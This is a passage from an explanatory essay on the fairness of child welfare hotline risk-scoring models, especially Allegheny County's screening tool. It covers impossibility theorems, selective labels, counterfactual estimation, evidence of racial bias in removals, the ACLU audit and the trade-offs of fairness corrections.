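If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 referrals, with removal rates of 20 percent in Group A and 10 percent in Group B. In both groups, half of the flags are correct and the rule misses 40 percent of removals.

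| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 200 | 100 |
| Removals that the rule flags | 120 | 60 |
| All flags | 240 | 120 |
| Flags with no removal | 120 | 60 |
| Referrals with no removal | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

Flagged families are equally likely to face a removal in both groups, but among families that would never face one, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in Group B.

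The county could equalize the false positive rates by lowering Group A's to 6.7 percent, but if it kept PPV at 50 percent, the rule could flag only 53 of Group A's 200 removals instead of 120. Chouldechova made a similar calculation for COMPAS, where the false negative rate for Black defendants would have had to rise to about 70 percent. Alternatively, the county could raise Group B's false positive rate to 15 percent, the same as Group A's, by flagging another 75 Group B families who would never face a removal. Only 31 percent of the flagged families in Group B would then face a removal, and the extra investigations would help nobody in Group A. Chouldechova thinks it is best in some cases to give up equal PPV, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group, and that small departures from equal PPV can make the error rates much more balanced.

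Kleinberg and colleagues proved a parallel result for whole scores, with no cut-off. Apart from two special cases, no score can meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated in each group, the average score among children who have the outcome is the same in both groups, and so is the average among children who don't.

The reasoning is short. If scores are calibrated probabilities, a group's average score equals its removal rate p. Let x be the average score of children without a removal and y the average score of children with one. Then

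p = (1 − p)x + py

Equal treatment means that x and y are the same for both groups, so this equation has to hold at p = 0.2 and at p = 0.1. The right-hand side is a straight line in p, and a straight line that equals p at two points equals p everywhere. That forces x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If prediction isn't perfect, the two groups must have the same removal rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' removal rates are nearly equal.

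Screeners who judged risk in their heads, or by points on a form, would face the same conflict as a computer model. A critic can therefore find some measure on which almost any tool is unfair, and a disparity alone isn't a reason to go back to unaided judgment. But the theorem doesn't excuse every disparity, since a model may be much further from fairness than the theorem makes unavoidable. Audits have measured how far some of the models in use fall short.

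### When some removals are mistakes

So far the example has treated every removal as correct. Suppose instead that 100 children in each group are in danger. In Group B, the county removes only those 100. In Group A, it removes the 100 endangered children and another 100 who would have been safe at home, perhaps because investigators judge Group A's parents more harshly. The rule flags both kinds of removed children at the same rate, so in Group A it flags 60 of the endangered children and 60 of the others.

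| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are right, judged by removals | 50% | 50% |
| Share of flags that are right, judged by danger | 25% | 50% |
| False positive rate, judged by removals | 15% | 6.7% |
| False positive rate, judged by danger | 20% | 6.7% |

Only 60 of Group A's 240 flags (25%) are correct, and the other 180 fall on families whose children are safe. But an auditor with only the removal records would find flags equally reliable in both groups and conclude that the tool satisfies predictive parity. The records would be the same if all 200 of Group A's removals had been necessary.

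The defence based on the impossibility theorem also fails here. Measured by danger, both groups have the same rate, 10 percent, and equal rates are one of the two cases where all the fairness definitions can hold at once. The conflict between the definitions, which looked mathematically unavoidable, came from the extra removals.

Chouldechova raised the same problem about her own analysis. She wanted to know who reoffended but could see only whom the police caught. She cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more readily, a fairness test based on recorded offences can mislead.

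### Outcomes that nobody observes, and outcomes that help has changed

Removal also has the problem of selective labels, because a county sees the outcome only for families it investigates. If screeners opened some referrals and closed similar ones, the outcomes of the opened cases can be used to estimate those of the closed cases. But suppose screeners had always closed calls like the teacher's about two hungry siblings and an unpaid gas bill. The records would then hold no outcomes for such families, and a model's estimate for them would be a guess based on families with different problems.

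Investigations also change outcomes. Suppose the county does investigate the siblings' family, a caseworker gets the gas back on and arranges food, and the children stay at home. A high score for that family would count as a false positive even if the danger was real and the help removed it.

A fair model can look unfair when an intervention prevents the outcome it predicted. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a school that predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring always works, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Even a perfect model will seem to produce more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flagged got a tutor and passed. Similarly, if a county investigates Black families more often and the investigations help, its records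 can make a fair model seem to produce more false alarms about Black families.

### Estimating risk without an investigation

Coston and colleagues try to estimate what would happen to each family if the county did nothing. They predict whether a family will be referred again within six months, which the county can observe even for families it doesn't investigate. An ordinary model would learn from all past referrals, whether or not the county investigated them. If investigations had made families with a history of violence safer, such a model would treat that history as a sign of low risk, and screeners who trusted the model would close the cases where investigation does the most good.

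The alternative model, called counterfactual, learns only from referrals that the county screened out. Using it for all families requires three assumptions. One is that investigating one family doesn't change another family's outcome, which is plausible if all the children in a household receive the same decision. Another is that every referral had some chance of being screened out. Researchers can drop referrals that had no chance of this, since screeners don't need scores for them.

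The last assumption is much harder to defend. The records must include everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the family's later risk. Coston and colleagues call this untestable but reasonable, because their data include the type of allegation and the workers' own ratings of risk and danger. But screeners also hear the caller. If they opened investigations because callers sounded frightened, the families they did not investigate were safer than investigated families with similar records, and a model that learns from the former will underestimate the danger in the latter.

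Judging the model is a separate problem, since nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. Coston and colleagues use a method called doubly robust estimation. It starts with a predicted risk m for every referral and then corrects the prediction using the screened-out cases, where the result y (1 for a new referral, 0 for none) is known:

- screened in: m
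- screened out: m + (y − m)/(1 − π)

Here π is the estimated chance that the county would screen in a referral of that kind. Suppose 100 similar referrals have a predicted risk of 30 percent, the county screens in three quarters of them, and the true risk without an investigation is 40 percent. Of the 25 families screened out, 10 have a new referral, 2.5 more than the predicted 7.5. Each screened-out family represents four families, so the correction is 10. Adding it to the predicted 30 gives 40, the true figure. The method also works if the prediction is right and the estimate of π is wrong, because the prediction errors then average to zero however they are weighted. It fails if both are wrong, or if the records leave out something important.

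Coston and colleagues tested these methods on more than 30,000 Allegheny referrals, each with over 1,000 pieces of information. The ordinary model looked better when they checked both models against recorded outcomes. Under the doubly robust check, the counterfactual model ranked families better and its probabilities were closer to the truth, while the ordinary model underestimated risk for both Black and white families. The counterfactual model also looked badly calibrated by race against recorded outcomes, but not under the doubly robust check. The researchers attribute the apparent miscalibration to the county having investigated Black families more often, which lowered their later risk.

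They then tested both models on an outcome neither was trained on, removal among investigated families. The ordinary model's AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the counterfactual model's was 0.62. If the county screened in the half of referrals with the highest scores, it would close nearly half of the cases that ended in removal using the ordinary model, and 27 percent using the counterfactual model. This is good evidence that ignoring the effect of investigations can ruin a model that predicts new referrals. It is weaker evidence about the AFST, which predicts removal among investigated families and reached an AUC of about 0.76 on that task.

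Counties also face an awkward choice between predicting removal and predicting re-referral. They see removal only for some families, and it reflects their own decisions. They can see re-referral for nearly everyone, but it reflects callers' decisions and can be a poor sign of danger, which is partly why Allegheny dropped its re-referral model.

Coston and colleagues also show that making a model fair on recorded outcomes can make it less fair in reality. Parity on one guarantees parity on the other only under conditions that rarely hold, and those conditions fail if one race gets more help than another at the same level of risk. They simulated two groups in which 40 percent of people would have a bad outcome without help. Help cut that risk by nine tenths, and 71 percent of one group got it but only 40 percent of the other. The unadjusted scores made equal errors about both groups. A standard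 correction equalized the errors on recorded outcomes, but it raised the measure of missed risk from 0.50 for both groups to 0.64 for the group that had got less help and 0.58 for the other. They did not repeat this on the Allegheny data, because re-referral rates and error rates there were already balanced by race.

### Learning from screeners who agree

Another way to avoid relying on removal as the outcome to predict is to use what experienced staff know. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, start from the fact that many children at risk don't need to leave home. A model that predicts removal may give these children low scores even though any screener would want someone to visit. A county that followed such a model closely might end up investigating mainly the families it was going to separate.

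Their method looks for referrals on which nearly all screeners would decide the same way. Only one screener handles each referral, so they first build a model that predicts the screener's decision from the records, and keep the referrals where it predicts one decision with at least 95 percent confidence. Some of that confidence may come from one screener's habits, for instance if the same person takes most of the calls on a night shift. To rule this out, they estimate how each prediction would change if one screener's past decisions counted slightly more, and discard the referrals whose predictions depend heavily on one or a few screeners. They train the final model on the screeners' shared decision for the referrals that remain and on recorded removals for all others.

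This helps with selective labels where statistical corrections fail. If screeners always closed a certain kind of referral, no weighting of past cases can recover the missing outcomes, but the screeners' agreement still gives some information about those referrals.

The researchers tested the method on 46,544 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a risk score. They held back two outcomes from every model: whether the investigator confirmed the allegation and whether the county offered the family services. A model that predicted removal did poorly at finding families with either outcome. A model that predicted screeners' decisions found many more of them but was much worse at predicting removal. The combined model was considerably better than the removal model on confirmed allegations and services, and it predicted removal about as well. Logistic regression gave similar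 results to neural networks, so a county wouldn't need a complex model to use the idea. For the two hungry siblings, whose family may need services and not foster care, the combined model is probably more useful.

The method assumes that screeners are right when they agree, and the data can't test that assumption. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated expert decisions about emergency-room patients to test the effect of shared prejudice. When half of the simulated experts turned away every woman, the combined model's AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.80 for a model that learned only from outcomes. When all of the experts did so, the combined model's AUC fell to 0.60. Milder prejudice did little harm even if every expert shared it, because the method uses only near-unanimous decisions.

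In the Allegheny data, the method hardly changed the racial mix of high scores. Calls about at least one Black child made up 50.0 percent of the combined model's top quarter of scores and 48.8 percent of the removal model's, compared with 40.5 percent of all calls. This shows that the screeners' decisions added little racial skew to any already in the removal record. It can't show whether the removal record itself was skewed, and the two held-back outcomes are also decisions by staff of the same agency.

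### Evidence of bias in the removal record

Testing whether removals are racially biased requires comparing children of different races who face the same danger. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) does this with more than 200,000 maltreatment allegations in Michigan. It measures unwarranted disparity, the difference in treatment between Black and white children who have the same potential for future maltreatment at home. It uses a new investigation within six months as a proxy for maltreatment.

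Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who was placed in foster care. Baron and colleagues address this problem using the way Michigan assigns cases. A call goes to whichever screener has waited longest, and local offices assign most investigations by rotation, so which worker a family gets is close to random. If a worker never placed a child in foster care, all of that worker's families would stay together, and because of the near-random assignment, their later outcomes would show the average risk for all families. No worker has a placement rate of zero, but many come close, so the researchers extrapolate to zero from the trend in outcomes among those workers.

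Given the average risk for each race, subtraction gives the share of children in danger who were screened in. If 14 percent of a group would have a new investigation, and 7 percent of the group had one after a screener closed their referral, then screeners had screened in the other 7 percent, or half of the children in danger.

Michigan's screeners opened investigations on Black children 5 percentage points (8 percent) more often than on white children with the same potential for maltreatment. Investigators then placed Black children in foster care 1.7 percentage points (about 50 percent) more often. Across both steps, a call about a Black child was 55 percent more likely to end in foster care. Screeners accounted for 13 to 19 percent of this gap and investigators for the rest.

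The gap is far wider among children who were in danger by the study's measure, at about 4 percentage points across all calls, compared with about 0.5 points among the other children:

| Share placed in foster care | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| All calls, new investigation likely if left at home | 7.9% | 3.9% |
| Investigated, new investigation likely if left at home | 13.4% | 7.6% |
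| Investigated, new investigation unlikely | 2.9% | 2.1% |

Baron and colleagues conclude that the system's larger failure may be leaving white children in dangerous homes, rather than removing Black children unnecessarily. They cite earlier research on Michigan, which found that foster care reduced later maltreatment and criminal convictions among children whose placement depended on which investigator they were assigned. By their rough calculation, lowering Black children's placement rate to that of white children would widen the racial gap in adult convictions by 10 percent. The calculation leaves out the harm of separation to parents, and foster care may help children less in other states.

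A model trained on such records would have a different flaw from the one in the earlier example. Suppose all 200 of Group A's removals were necessary, and Group B also has 200 children in danger but the county removes only 100 of them. If the rule flags the 100 overlooked children as rarely as it flags safe ones, it misses 133 of Group B's 200 endangered children and 80 of Group A's. The removal records would look the same as before, so a county that knows its removals are biased still has to find out the direction of the bias before it adjusts the scores.

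The study's main assumptions hold up fairly well. Children's recorded characteristics don't predict which screener or investigator they get. Only about 2 percent of calls end in foster care, so the extrapolation to a foster care rate of zero is short. Even if the researchers assume the best or the worst about every child in foster care, the screeners' disparity stays between 4.95 and 5.1 points and the investigators' between 1.2 and 2.1. Investigators may also change a family's risk in ways other than removal, such as by offering services. Allowing for this widens the range, but it reaches zero only if the effects are much larger than the evidence suggests.

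The study's measure of danger, a new investigation, is more open to challenge because it requires someone to call again and a screener to act on the call. If callers report Black families too readily, some of the Black children the study counts as endangered were safe. Baron and colleagues argue that this would make the true disparity larger than their estimate. It would also weaken their suggestion that Black children benefit from the higher placement rate. The results are similar when the study uses other time limits, or when it uses confirmed maltreatment or later foster care instead of a new investigation.

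The behaviour of investigators is harder to explain by differences between families. White investigators placed endangered Black children 8.4 percentage points more often than endangered white children, while Black investigators placed endangered white children 5.7 points more often than endangered Black children. Because most of Michigan's investigators are white, endangered Black children are placed more often overall. Researchers have since applied the same approach to Allegheny County's records.

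### How much of the gap comes from differences in risk

By age 18, 53 percent of Black children and 28 percent of white children in the United States have been through a child welfare investigation, and 10 percent of Black children and 5 percent of white children have spent time in foster care. Some researchers think these gaps mostly reflect the conditions in which children live. Drake, Jolley and colleagues (2011, *Pediatrics*) concluded that bias in the child welfare system was not a large-scale driver of racial differences and that reducing the risks facing Black families would do more to close them.

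In *Racial/ethnic differences in Child Protective Services reporting, substantiation, and placement*, Drake, Jones and colleagues (2023) used national data from 2005 to 2019 to compare the Black–white gap in reports to child protection agencies with the gaps in risks and harms that other bodies record, such as child poverty and infant mortality. They found no evidence that callers over-reported Black children relative to these measures. Black children were almost twice as likely as white children to be the subject of a report, but the gaps in underlying risk were even larger, according to *Data Show Disparities in Referrals to Child Protective Services Largely a Result*, a summary from the Brown School at Drake's university. In 2019, 31 percent of Black children and 10 percent of white children lived in poor households, according to *What kind of "poverty" predicts CPS contact*, a review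 of the research.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the gap in reports is mainly due to prejudice among callers, but its strength depends on whether poverty and infant deaths are good proxies for maltreatment. A Black family may be poor, or lose a baby, for reasons that have nothing to do with how the parents treat their children. According to the review above, income poverty also predicts contact with child protection less well for Black families than for white ones. If poverty leads people to report hardship as "neglect", the comparison explains the gap without showing that the reports were right.

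Hospital staff's suspicions may be another source of bias. Salimi-Jazi, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Child Abuse Identification and Inpatient Treatment*, studied records representing 634,309 children admitted to hospitals with injuries. Staff suspected abuse more often when the child was Black, even after the researchers accounted for socioeconomic factors and hospital type. But the data cover only suspected abuse, so they can't show whether doctors suspected Black parents too readily or whether there was a real difference that the controls missed.

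The Michigan study and the national one look at different stages, and both may be right. Drake and colleagues ask whether too many calls concern Black children, given the risks those children face. Baron and colleagues study only children who have already been reported. Among those children in Michigan, white children were slightly more likely than Black children to have a new investigation if they stayed at home (14.1 percent compared with 12.9 percent). By that measure, greater risk can't explain why Black children there went into foster care more often after a call. It could still explain why people called about them more often.

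A hotline model scores only families that someone has reported, and it is trained on the decisions investigators and judges then made, so a disparity like Michigan's would directly affect its estimates. Its inputs, such as earlier referrals, jail records and public insurance, also reflect the unequal conditions that Drake and colleagues describe.

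## Fairness audits of the models in use

A fairness audit examines a model's scores, whereas the Michigan study measured people's decisions. Auditors run the model, or a copy of it, on past referrals and compare the results for different groups of families. They may also change part of the design and run it again. Because nobody acts on these scores, an audit can't show whether a tool makes children safer or whether screeners follow it.

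Two teams have published detailed audits of the AFST, and neither is neutral. Chouldechova and colleagues, who included the tool's developers, published theirs in 2018. The ACLU, a civil rights organisation, published *The Devil is in the Details* in 2023 with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit. Four foundations, including Ford and Open Society, funded HRDAG's part, according to its *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023).

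The 2018 audit found that the scores overstated the risk of removal for white children compared with Black children. The 2023 audit found that the design labels a larger share of Black households than of other households as high-risk. Both findings can be true, but a county that corrected one gap would usually widen the other.

### What a score of 20 meant for Black and white children

Chouldechova and colleagues tested a rebuilt copy of the first AFST and a random forest on 14,417 records of screened-in children that they had kept out of training. They first checked calibration by calculating, for each score from 1 to 20, the shares of Black and white children with that score who had entered foster care within two years.

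Among children who scored 20 on the AFST copy, 50 percent of Black children and 30 percent of white children had entered foster care. A white child who scored 20 had about the same chance of removal as a Black child who scored 18. The copy was also poorly calibrated at scores 1 to 5. The random forest had a similar problem at the top of the scale and a much smaller one at the bottom.

The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) made "screen in" the default at a score of 18, and a white family could reach that score with a lower chance of having a child removed than a Black family. If removals are a good measure of danger, the score was too harsh on white families, which is the opposite of what many critics of the tool would expect.

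But removals may not be a good measure of danger. Suppose Allegheny's investigators, like Michigan's, placed Black children in foster care about 50 percent more often than white children in equal danger. If 30 percent of the white children at some level of danger entered foster care, 45 percent of the Black children would. Most of the gap at score 20 could appear this way even if the score measured danger equally well for both races. The audit used only removal records, so it can't show whether the gap came from the score or from investigators' decisions.

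Chouldechova and colleagues also compared error rates. The models ranked children about equally well within each race, apart from children whose race the county had not recorded. But at the cut-off that flags the riskiest quarter of children, the AFST copy's false positive and false negative rates differed considerably between groups. Mixed-race children had a significantly higher false positive rate, which could lead people to think that the county investigates mixed-race families too readily. The researchers found no strong sign of bias in a similar check by poverty status and sex.

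The researchers did not try to remove these differences. A calibrated score must have some imbalance in error rates when groups have different removal rates, as the theorems in the previous section show. The researchers also said that an investigation can be justified even if no removal follows. They did not take a position on which trade-offs the county should accept.

They also proposed an "oracle test" for separating problems of prediction from other problems. The test is to ask whether a concern about the tool would remain even if it could perfectly predict which children will enter foster care. If so, a better model can't fix it. Two such concerns are that removal is a poor stand-in for harm and that a forecast doesn't show what would help the family.

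### What the developers changed

In 2018 the team was still looking for the cause of the calibration gap and said it might recalibrate the scores within each race. White children who score 20 enter foster care 30 percent of the time, so they would instead receive the score at which 30 percent of all children do. Recalibration would not change the order of children within each race or the AUC for each race, but fewer white families would reach the high-risk threshold, and the racial gap in flags would grow.

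The gap remained in the second version. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported a slight difference in how often flags were right, which suggested that scores were too high for children who were not Black relative to Black children. All four methods they tried had this problem. The model was also slightly worse at ranking Black children, with an AUC of 0.744 compared with 0.774 for others.

The developers judged this acceptable because the high-risk rule separated children about equally well within each race. With the LASSO, a flagged Black child was 3.1 times as likely to enter foster care as an unflagged one, and the ratio for other children was 3.2. The ratios for XGBoost were further apart, at 2.5 and 3.3, which counted in favour of the LASSO. Equal ratios are a weaker guarantee than calibration, though. Suppose 48 percent of flagged Black children and 16 percent of unflagged ones enter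 foster care, while the figures for white children are 30 and 10 percent. The ratio is 3 in both groups, but a flagged Black child is still much more likely to be removed than a flagged white child.

Hospital records, which don't depend on the child protection agency's decisions, showed a less even result. Among children who were not Black, those flagged as high risk had 1.60 times the odds of a later abuse injury compared with those not flagged. Among Black children, the figure was 1.23. By this measure, the high-risk label was a weaker predictor of abuse injury for Black children. These figures compare children within each racial group, so they don't show whether flagged Black and white children face the same risk of injury.

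### Testing the design one choice at a time

The ACLU and its partner asked how much each of the developers' choices mattered. The county gave them the weights of several versions, three months of live scores from early 2021, and anonymised records with about 800 variables, much like those used to develop the second version. They mostly studied the weights in use in July 2021, which they call version 2.1. They recalculated the scores under other display rules and retrained the model without some inputs.

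Outside auditors depend on the data a county gives them. In April 2022 Allegheny sent an updated dataset to another team that had studied racial gaps in screening, and two days later the team published a new analysis, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The ACLU's data also differed slightly from the developers' data, and its baseline AUC was 0.739, compared with the developers' published 0.760.

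The table gives the main results. The auditors use "ever-in" for inputs that record whether a person has ever appeared in a database.

| Design choice | What the test found | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty bands, each child scored alone | Similar shares of Black and non-Black families at every score except 1 and 20 | Often the highest |
| Household's highest score | Scores rise for all families, and more for Black households | Sometimes lower |
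| High-risk label | 33% of Black households get it, and 20% of others | Sometimes lower |
| Juvenile probation inputs | Without them, the share of probation-affected families labelled high-risk falls by over 10% | 0.739 to 0.737 |
| "Ever-in" inputs, including jail | Without them, the racial gap in labels on referrals with five or more people falls from 17.4 to 15.6 points | 0.739 to 0.737 |
| Behavioral health inputs | A record for the alleged perpetrator adds 0 to 3 points to a child's score | Falls by less than 0.01 |

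### Bands, the highest score and the threshold

The bands alone make little difference to the racial mix of scores, except at the two ends of the scale. The auditors object mainly that the bands mislead people. Fewer than half of the children who score 20 are later removed from their homes, though the score sounds extreme. The developers also set the cut-offs using referrals from 2010 to 2014, so a score of 20 in 2021 meant being in the top 5 percent of those older records. Chouldechova and colleagues had already written that the choice of 20 bands was not principled and was under review, but the second version still used 20.

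Grouping estimates into score bands might also explain some of the calibration gap. A score of 20 covers every estimate above a certain point. If, among children who score 20, Black children tend to have higher estimates than white children, a larger share of them will enter foster care, even if the estimates are equally accurate for both groups. Showing screeners the estimated probability would remove this problem, but it would not correct any bias in the removal record.

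The household rule matters more. The audit gives the example of a call about a five-year-old whose siblings are 10 and 15. The children score 5, 10 and 18, from youngest to oldest, and the screener sees a high-risk label that comes entirely from the teenager's score. The county could have shown all three scores, or only the score of the alleged victim.

There is a case for the county's rule. Staff have to assess every child on a referral, as they had to before the AFST existed. The developers' own report calls the choice of which child to record as the victim "somewhat arbitrary". A screener also makes one decision for the whole household, so it makes sense to ask whether any child in it is at high risk.

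Assigning each household the highest score among its children widens gaps between groups. Suppose 12 percent of the children in one group and 18 percent in another score 18 or more, a gap of 6 points. If every household has three children and their scores are unrelated, 32 percent of households in the first group and 45 percent in the second have at least one such child, a gap of 13 points. Siblings share many inputs, so the real effect is smaller. Family size doesn't explain the gap between Black and other households, since Black households had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children.

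The rule also affects how accurate the tool appears. The developers mostly measured accuracy child by child, but screeners don't see the scores that way. The auditors tried six combinations of score and outcome, some for individual children and some for whole households. The tool often looked best under the developers' method. Methods closer to how the county uses the tool sometimes gave a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial differences in performance.

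They also used the cross-AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a removed child from one group above a child from another group who stayed at home. An ordinary AUC for each race compares children only with others of the same race, but a hotline ranks all children on one scale. On the cross-AUC, the tool did significantly worse for Black children under all six combinations.

The 33 percent and 20 percent in the table show the combined effect of the highest-score rule and the threshold of 18. The two effects can't be separated because the audit doesn't report the racial gap at other thresholds. During the rebuild, the developers considered a threshold of 16, which would have put many more families of every race under the rule. The gap was largest at a score of 20, so a higher threshold would probably increase the ratio between the two groups while flagging fewer families in each.

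The auditors followed the county in counting a household as Black if the records list at least one person on the referral as Black. Some of these households are racially mixed, and referrals that list more people are more likely to meet the definition. The auditors don't call the 13-point gap unfair, and the gap alone can't show whether it is. They object that fairness scores treat removal as the true outcome, although the tool may influence which families the county investigates and therefore which children it removes.

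### Jail, probation and behavioral health records

Some of the largest racial differences in the inputs were in juvenile probation. Black children recorded as alleged victims were almost three times as likely as white ones to be or have been on probation. At least one person had a probation history in 27 percent of Black households on referrals, compared with 9 percent of other households. At least one person had been in the county jail in 65 percent of Black households and 40 percent of others. The jail input counts any stay, even if the person was never convicted.

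The probation, behavioral health and "ever-in" inputs add very little accuracy. Removing the probation inputs lowers the AUC by 0.002, which means that among 1,000 pairs of children, each with one child who was removed from home and one who was not, the model would rank about two more pairs incorrectly. Removing the "ever-in" inputs lowers it by the same amount, and removing all three kinds of input lowers it by less than 0.01. The auditors conclude that keeping such inputs is a policy choice and not a technical necessity.

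The developers' work in Los Angeles supports this. They left out criminal history and ZIP codes there because residents feared that the tool would reinforce racial bias, according to *Not magic*, Ho and Burke's report for the Associated Press. That model still ranked families well. It is unknown whether Allegheny's tool would do equally well without jail records, but they are clearly not essential to a tool of this kind.

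The same tests suggest that removing inputs does little to reduce the racial gap. Without the "ever-in" inputs, the model recommends investigating large Black households 15.6 points more often than other large households, down from 17.4 points, so about nine tenths of the gap remains. Other inputs, such as earlier referrals, months in jail and births that Medicaid paid for, carry much of the same information, and the LASSO gives them more weight when the "ever-in" inputs are gone. The audit tested jail records only as part of this set, so it doesn't show what dropping all jail data would do.

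Version 2.1 used three inputs about behavioral health, the county's term for mental health and addiction services: whether the child had a record of these services, whether the alleged perpetrator had one, and how many days had passed since a parent last used them. The auditors compared people in the data who were identical on every input except the perpetrator's record. Those whose alleged perpetrator had a record scored up to three points higher.

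A change of up to three points could decide the outcome for the two hungry siblings. Suppose the five-year-old scores 16, and the man the teacher blames once saw a county therapist. If that record were new to the model and added two points, the score would be 18 and the default would become "screen in". A father who paid a private therapist would have no such record, so the input depends partly on income. Three points make no difference to the default for families far from the threshold, and we can't work out from the range of 0 to 3 how many families cross it.

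The second version left out most mental health diagnoses. According to the auditors, the third version again includes diagnoses that can count as disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act. A test of version 2.1 may therefore understate how much disability affects the scores screeners now see.

The audit shows that a disability record can raise a score, but not that the higher score is wrong. Testing that would require comparing how many children came to harm in families with and without such records at the same score. Comparing removals would be a start, but it would have the same weakness as the comparison by race. If judges and investigators are more willing to remove children from disabled parents, the model will look accurate for those parents even if it overstates their risk.

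### The county's reply

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by the time they published. In March, the county's spokesman did not answer Ho and Burke's detailed questions about the ACLU's criticisms. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services does not list the audit in the references of its 2024 review of research on such tools.

The county has defended its use of disability data. In January 2023 it told the Associated Press that the data help predict removal, that parents with disabilities may need extra support, and that other risk tools use similar information. It also said it had sometimes removed such inputs. Ho and Burke (2023) also report in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare* that the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers had begun to look into the tool. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers, gave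 a similar defence in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, saying she knew of no child welfare risk tool, on paper or computer, that ignores parents' mental health and substance use.

Traci LaLiberte, who studies disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that disabled parents are overrepresented in the system but that there is no evidence they harm their children more often. She and the county may both be right, because the county's claim is about removal rather than harm. If agencies remove disabled parents' children more readily than others, a disability record will predict removal well even if it doesn't predict harm.

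The developers also responded to the audit's opening quotation, a footnote from their 2017 report that calls the cut-off for choosing inputs "rather arbitrary". They told the Associated Press that the footnote referred to an exploration of more than 800 variables more than five years earlier. That is true of the model's first version, and the LASSO has since replaced that method. But their reply doesn't address the auditors' broader question of who should decide whether a family's probation history counts.

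On race, the county cites screeners' decisions after it adopted the tool. Its 2024 review and Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) both argue that the AFST is narrowing racial gaps. This evidence doesn't rebut the audit, because screeners can treat families more equally than before while a design choice still makes the scores less equal than they need to be. Later sections examine the evidence itself.

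### What a correction would cost

One way to equalize a model's treatment of two groups is to set a different threshold for each. The cost depends on which families change places. If the county keeps the number of investigations the same, then

removals missed = families swapped × (removal rate of those dropped − removal rate of those added)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 referrals, 400 concern Black households, close to their share of Allegheny's calls. At the audit's rates, the rule flags 132 Black households and 120 others, or 25.2 percent of all referrals. To flag 25.2 percent of each group, the county would raise the threshold for Black households, dropping 31 of them, and lower it for the others, adding 31. If removals followed for 35 percent of the dropped families and 25 percent of the added ones, the rule would catch about three fewer removals than the more than 110 it catches now.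 These two rates are invented, but families near a threshold tend to have similar risks.

So the loss in accuracy is small and may not be real. If some removals of Black children were unnecessary, some of those three "missed" cases are families the county should have left alone. If instead the county overlooks white children in danger, as Baron and colleagues suspect happens in Michigan, the added investigations may find some of them. But if the removal record is accurate, then to balance the totals, the change would leave a few endangered Black children without an investigation. It would also require the county to treat families differently by race, which American courts rarely let public agencies do.

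If removals are a sound measure of risk, the 2018 audit would justify moving the thresholds the other way. A white child's score of 20 would then indicate the same risk as a Black child's 18, so treating equal risk equally would mean a threshold of 18 for Black children and 20 for white children. The county would have to decide in which direction the removal record is skewed before it could choose between these corrections. Oregon built a "fairness correction" into its hotline tool, which it dropped in 2022.

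Another way is to build fairness into training. The LASSO already puts a price on weights, and a developer can put a price on the gap between groups too. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the weights) + μ × (gap between the groups)

The gap can be any difference the developer wants to shrink, such as the difference in average score between Black and white children who stayed at home. If μ is zero, the method is the ordinary LASSO. A larger μ narrows the gap more but makes the model less accurate.

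For example, suppose a probation history adds 0.50 to a family's total. About 27 percent of Black households and 9 percent of others have one, so it adds an average of 0.135 to the totals of Black households and 0.045 to the others, a gap of 0.09. Halving the weight halves the gap. The model loses some information about families of every race with a probation history. But it uses race only during training, so it can score a new family without knowing the family's race.

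If the developers delete the probation input, other inputs take over part of its role, which is probably why the ACLU's deletions closed so little of the gap. A penalty also reduces the influence of these proxies, because it lowers any weight that widens the gap. But nobody chose the resulting weights for a reason that a screener or parent would recognise, so the model becomes harder to explain.

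### Corrections tried on real data

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) tested corrections of the first kind in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. The models they studied help public programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety choose whom to serve with limited resources. By adjusting the selection for each group after training, they made the models substantially fairer with a negligible loss of accuracy. This goes against the common belief that making a model fairer must make it much less accurate, and it fits the small loss in the example above.

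In programmes that mostly offered help, fairness meant that people in need should have the same chance of getting it whatever their group. That standard doesn't transfer directly to a hotline, because an investigation can also harm a family. An audit of a hotline model therefore has to give as much weight to safe families flagged as to endangered children missed, and a correction that balances one of these errors across groups may unbalance the other.

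Barmomanesh (2025) tried the second kind of correction on New Zealand child protection data in *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*. Indigenous Māori children are overrepresented in the country's care and protection system, and a model trained on its records could make this worse. Barmomanesh used linked government records to build logistic regression, LASSO and XGBoost models that predict later care and protection concerns, and checked their calibration and error rates by ethnicity.

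The thesis then compares an ordinary logistic regression with versions trained under fairness constraints. A constraint works much like the penalty above, but it limits the gap instead of penalizing it. One version limited the difference in how often the model flagged Māori and other children. Another also limited the differences in false positive and true positive rates. Barmomanesh compared these models with each other and with the decisions made under the existing process.

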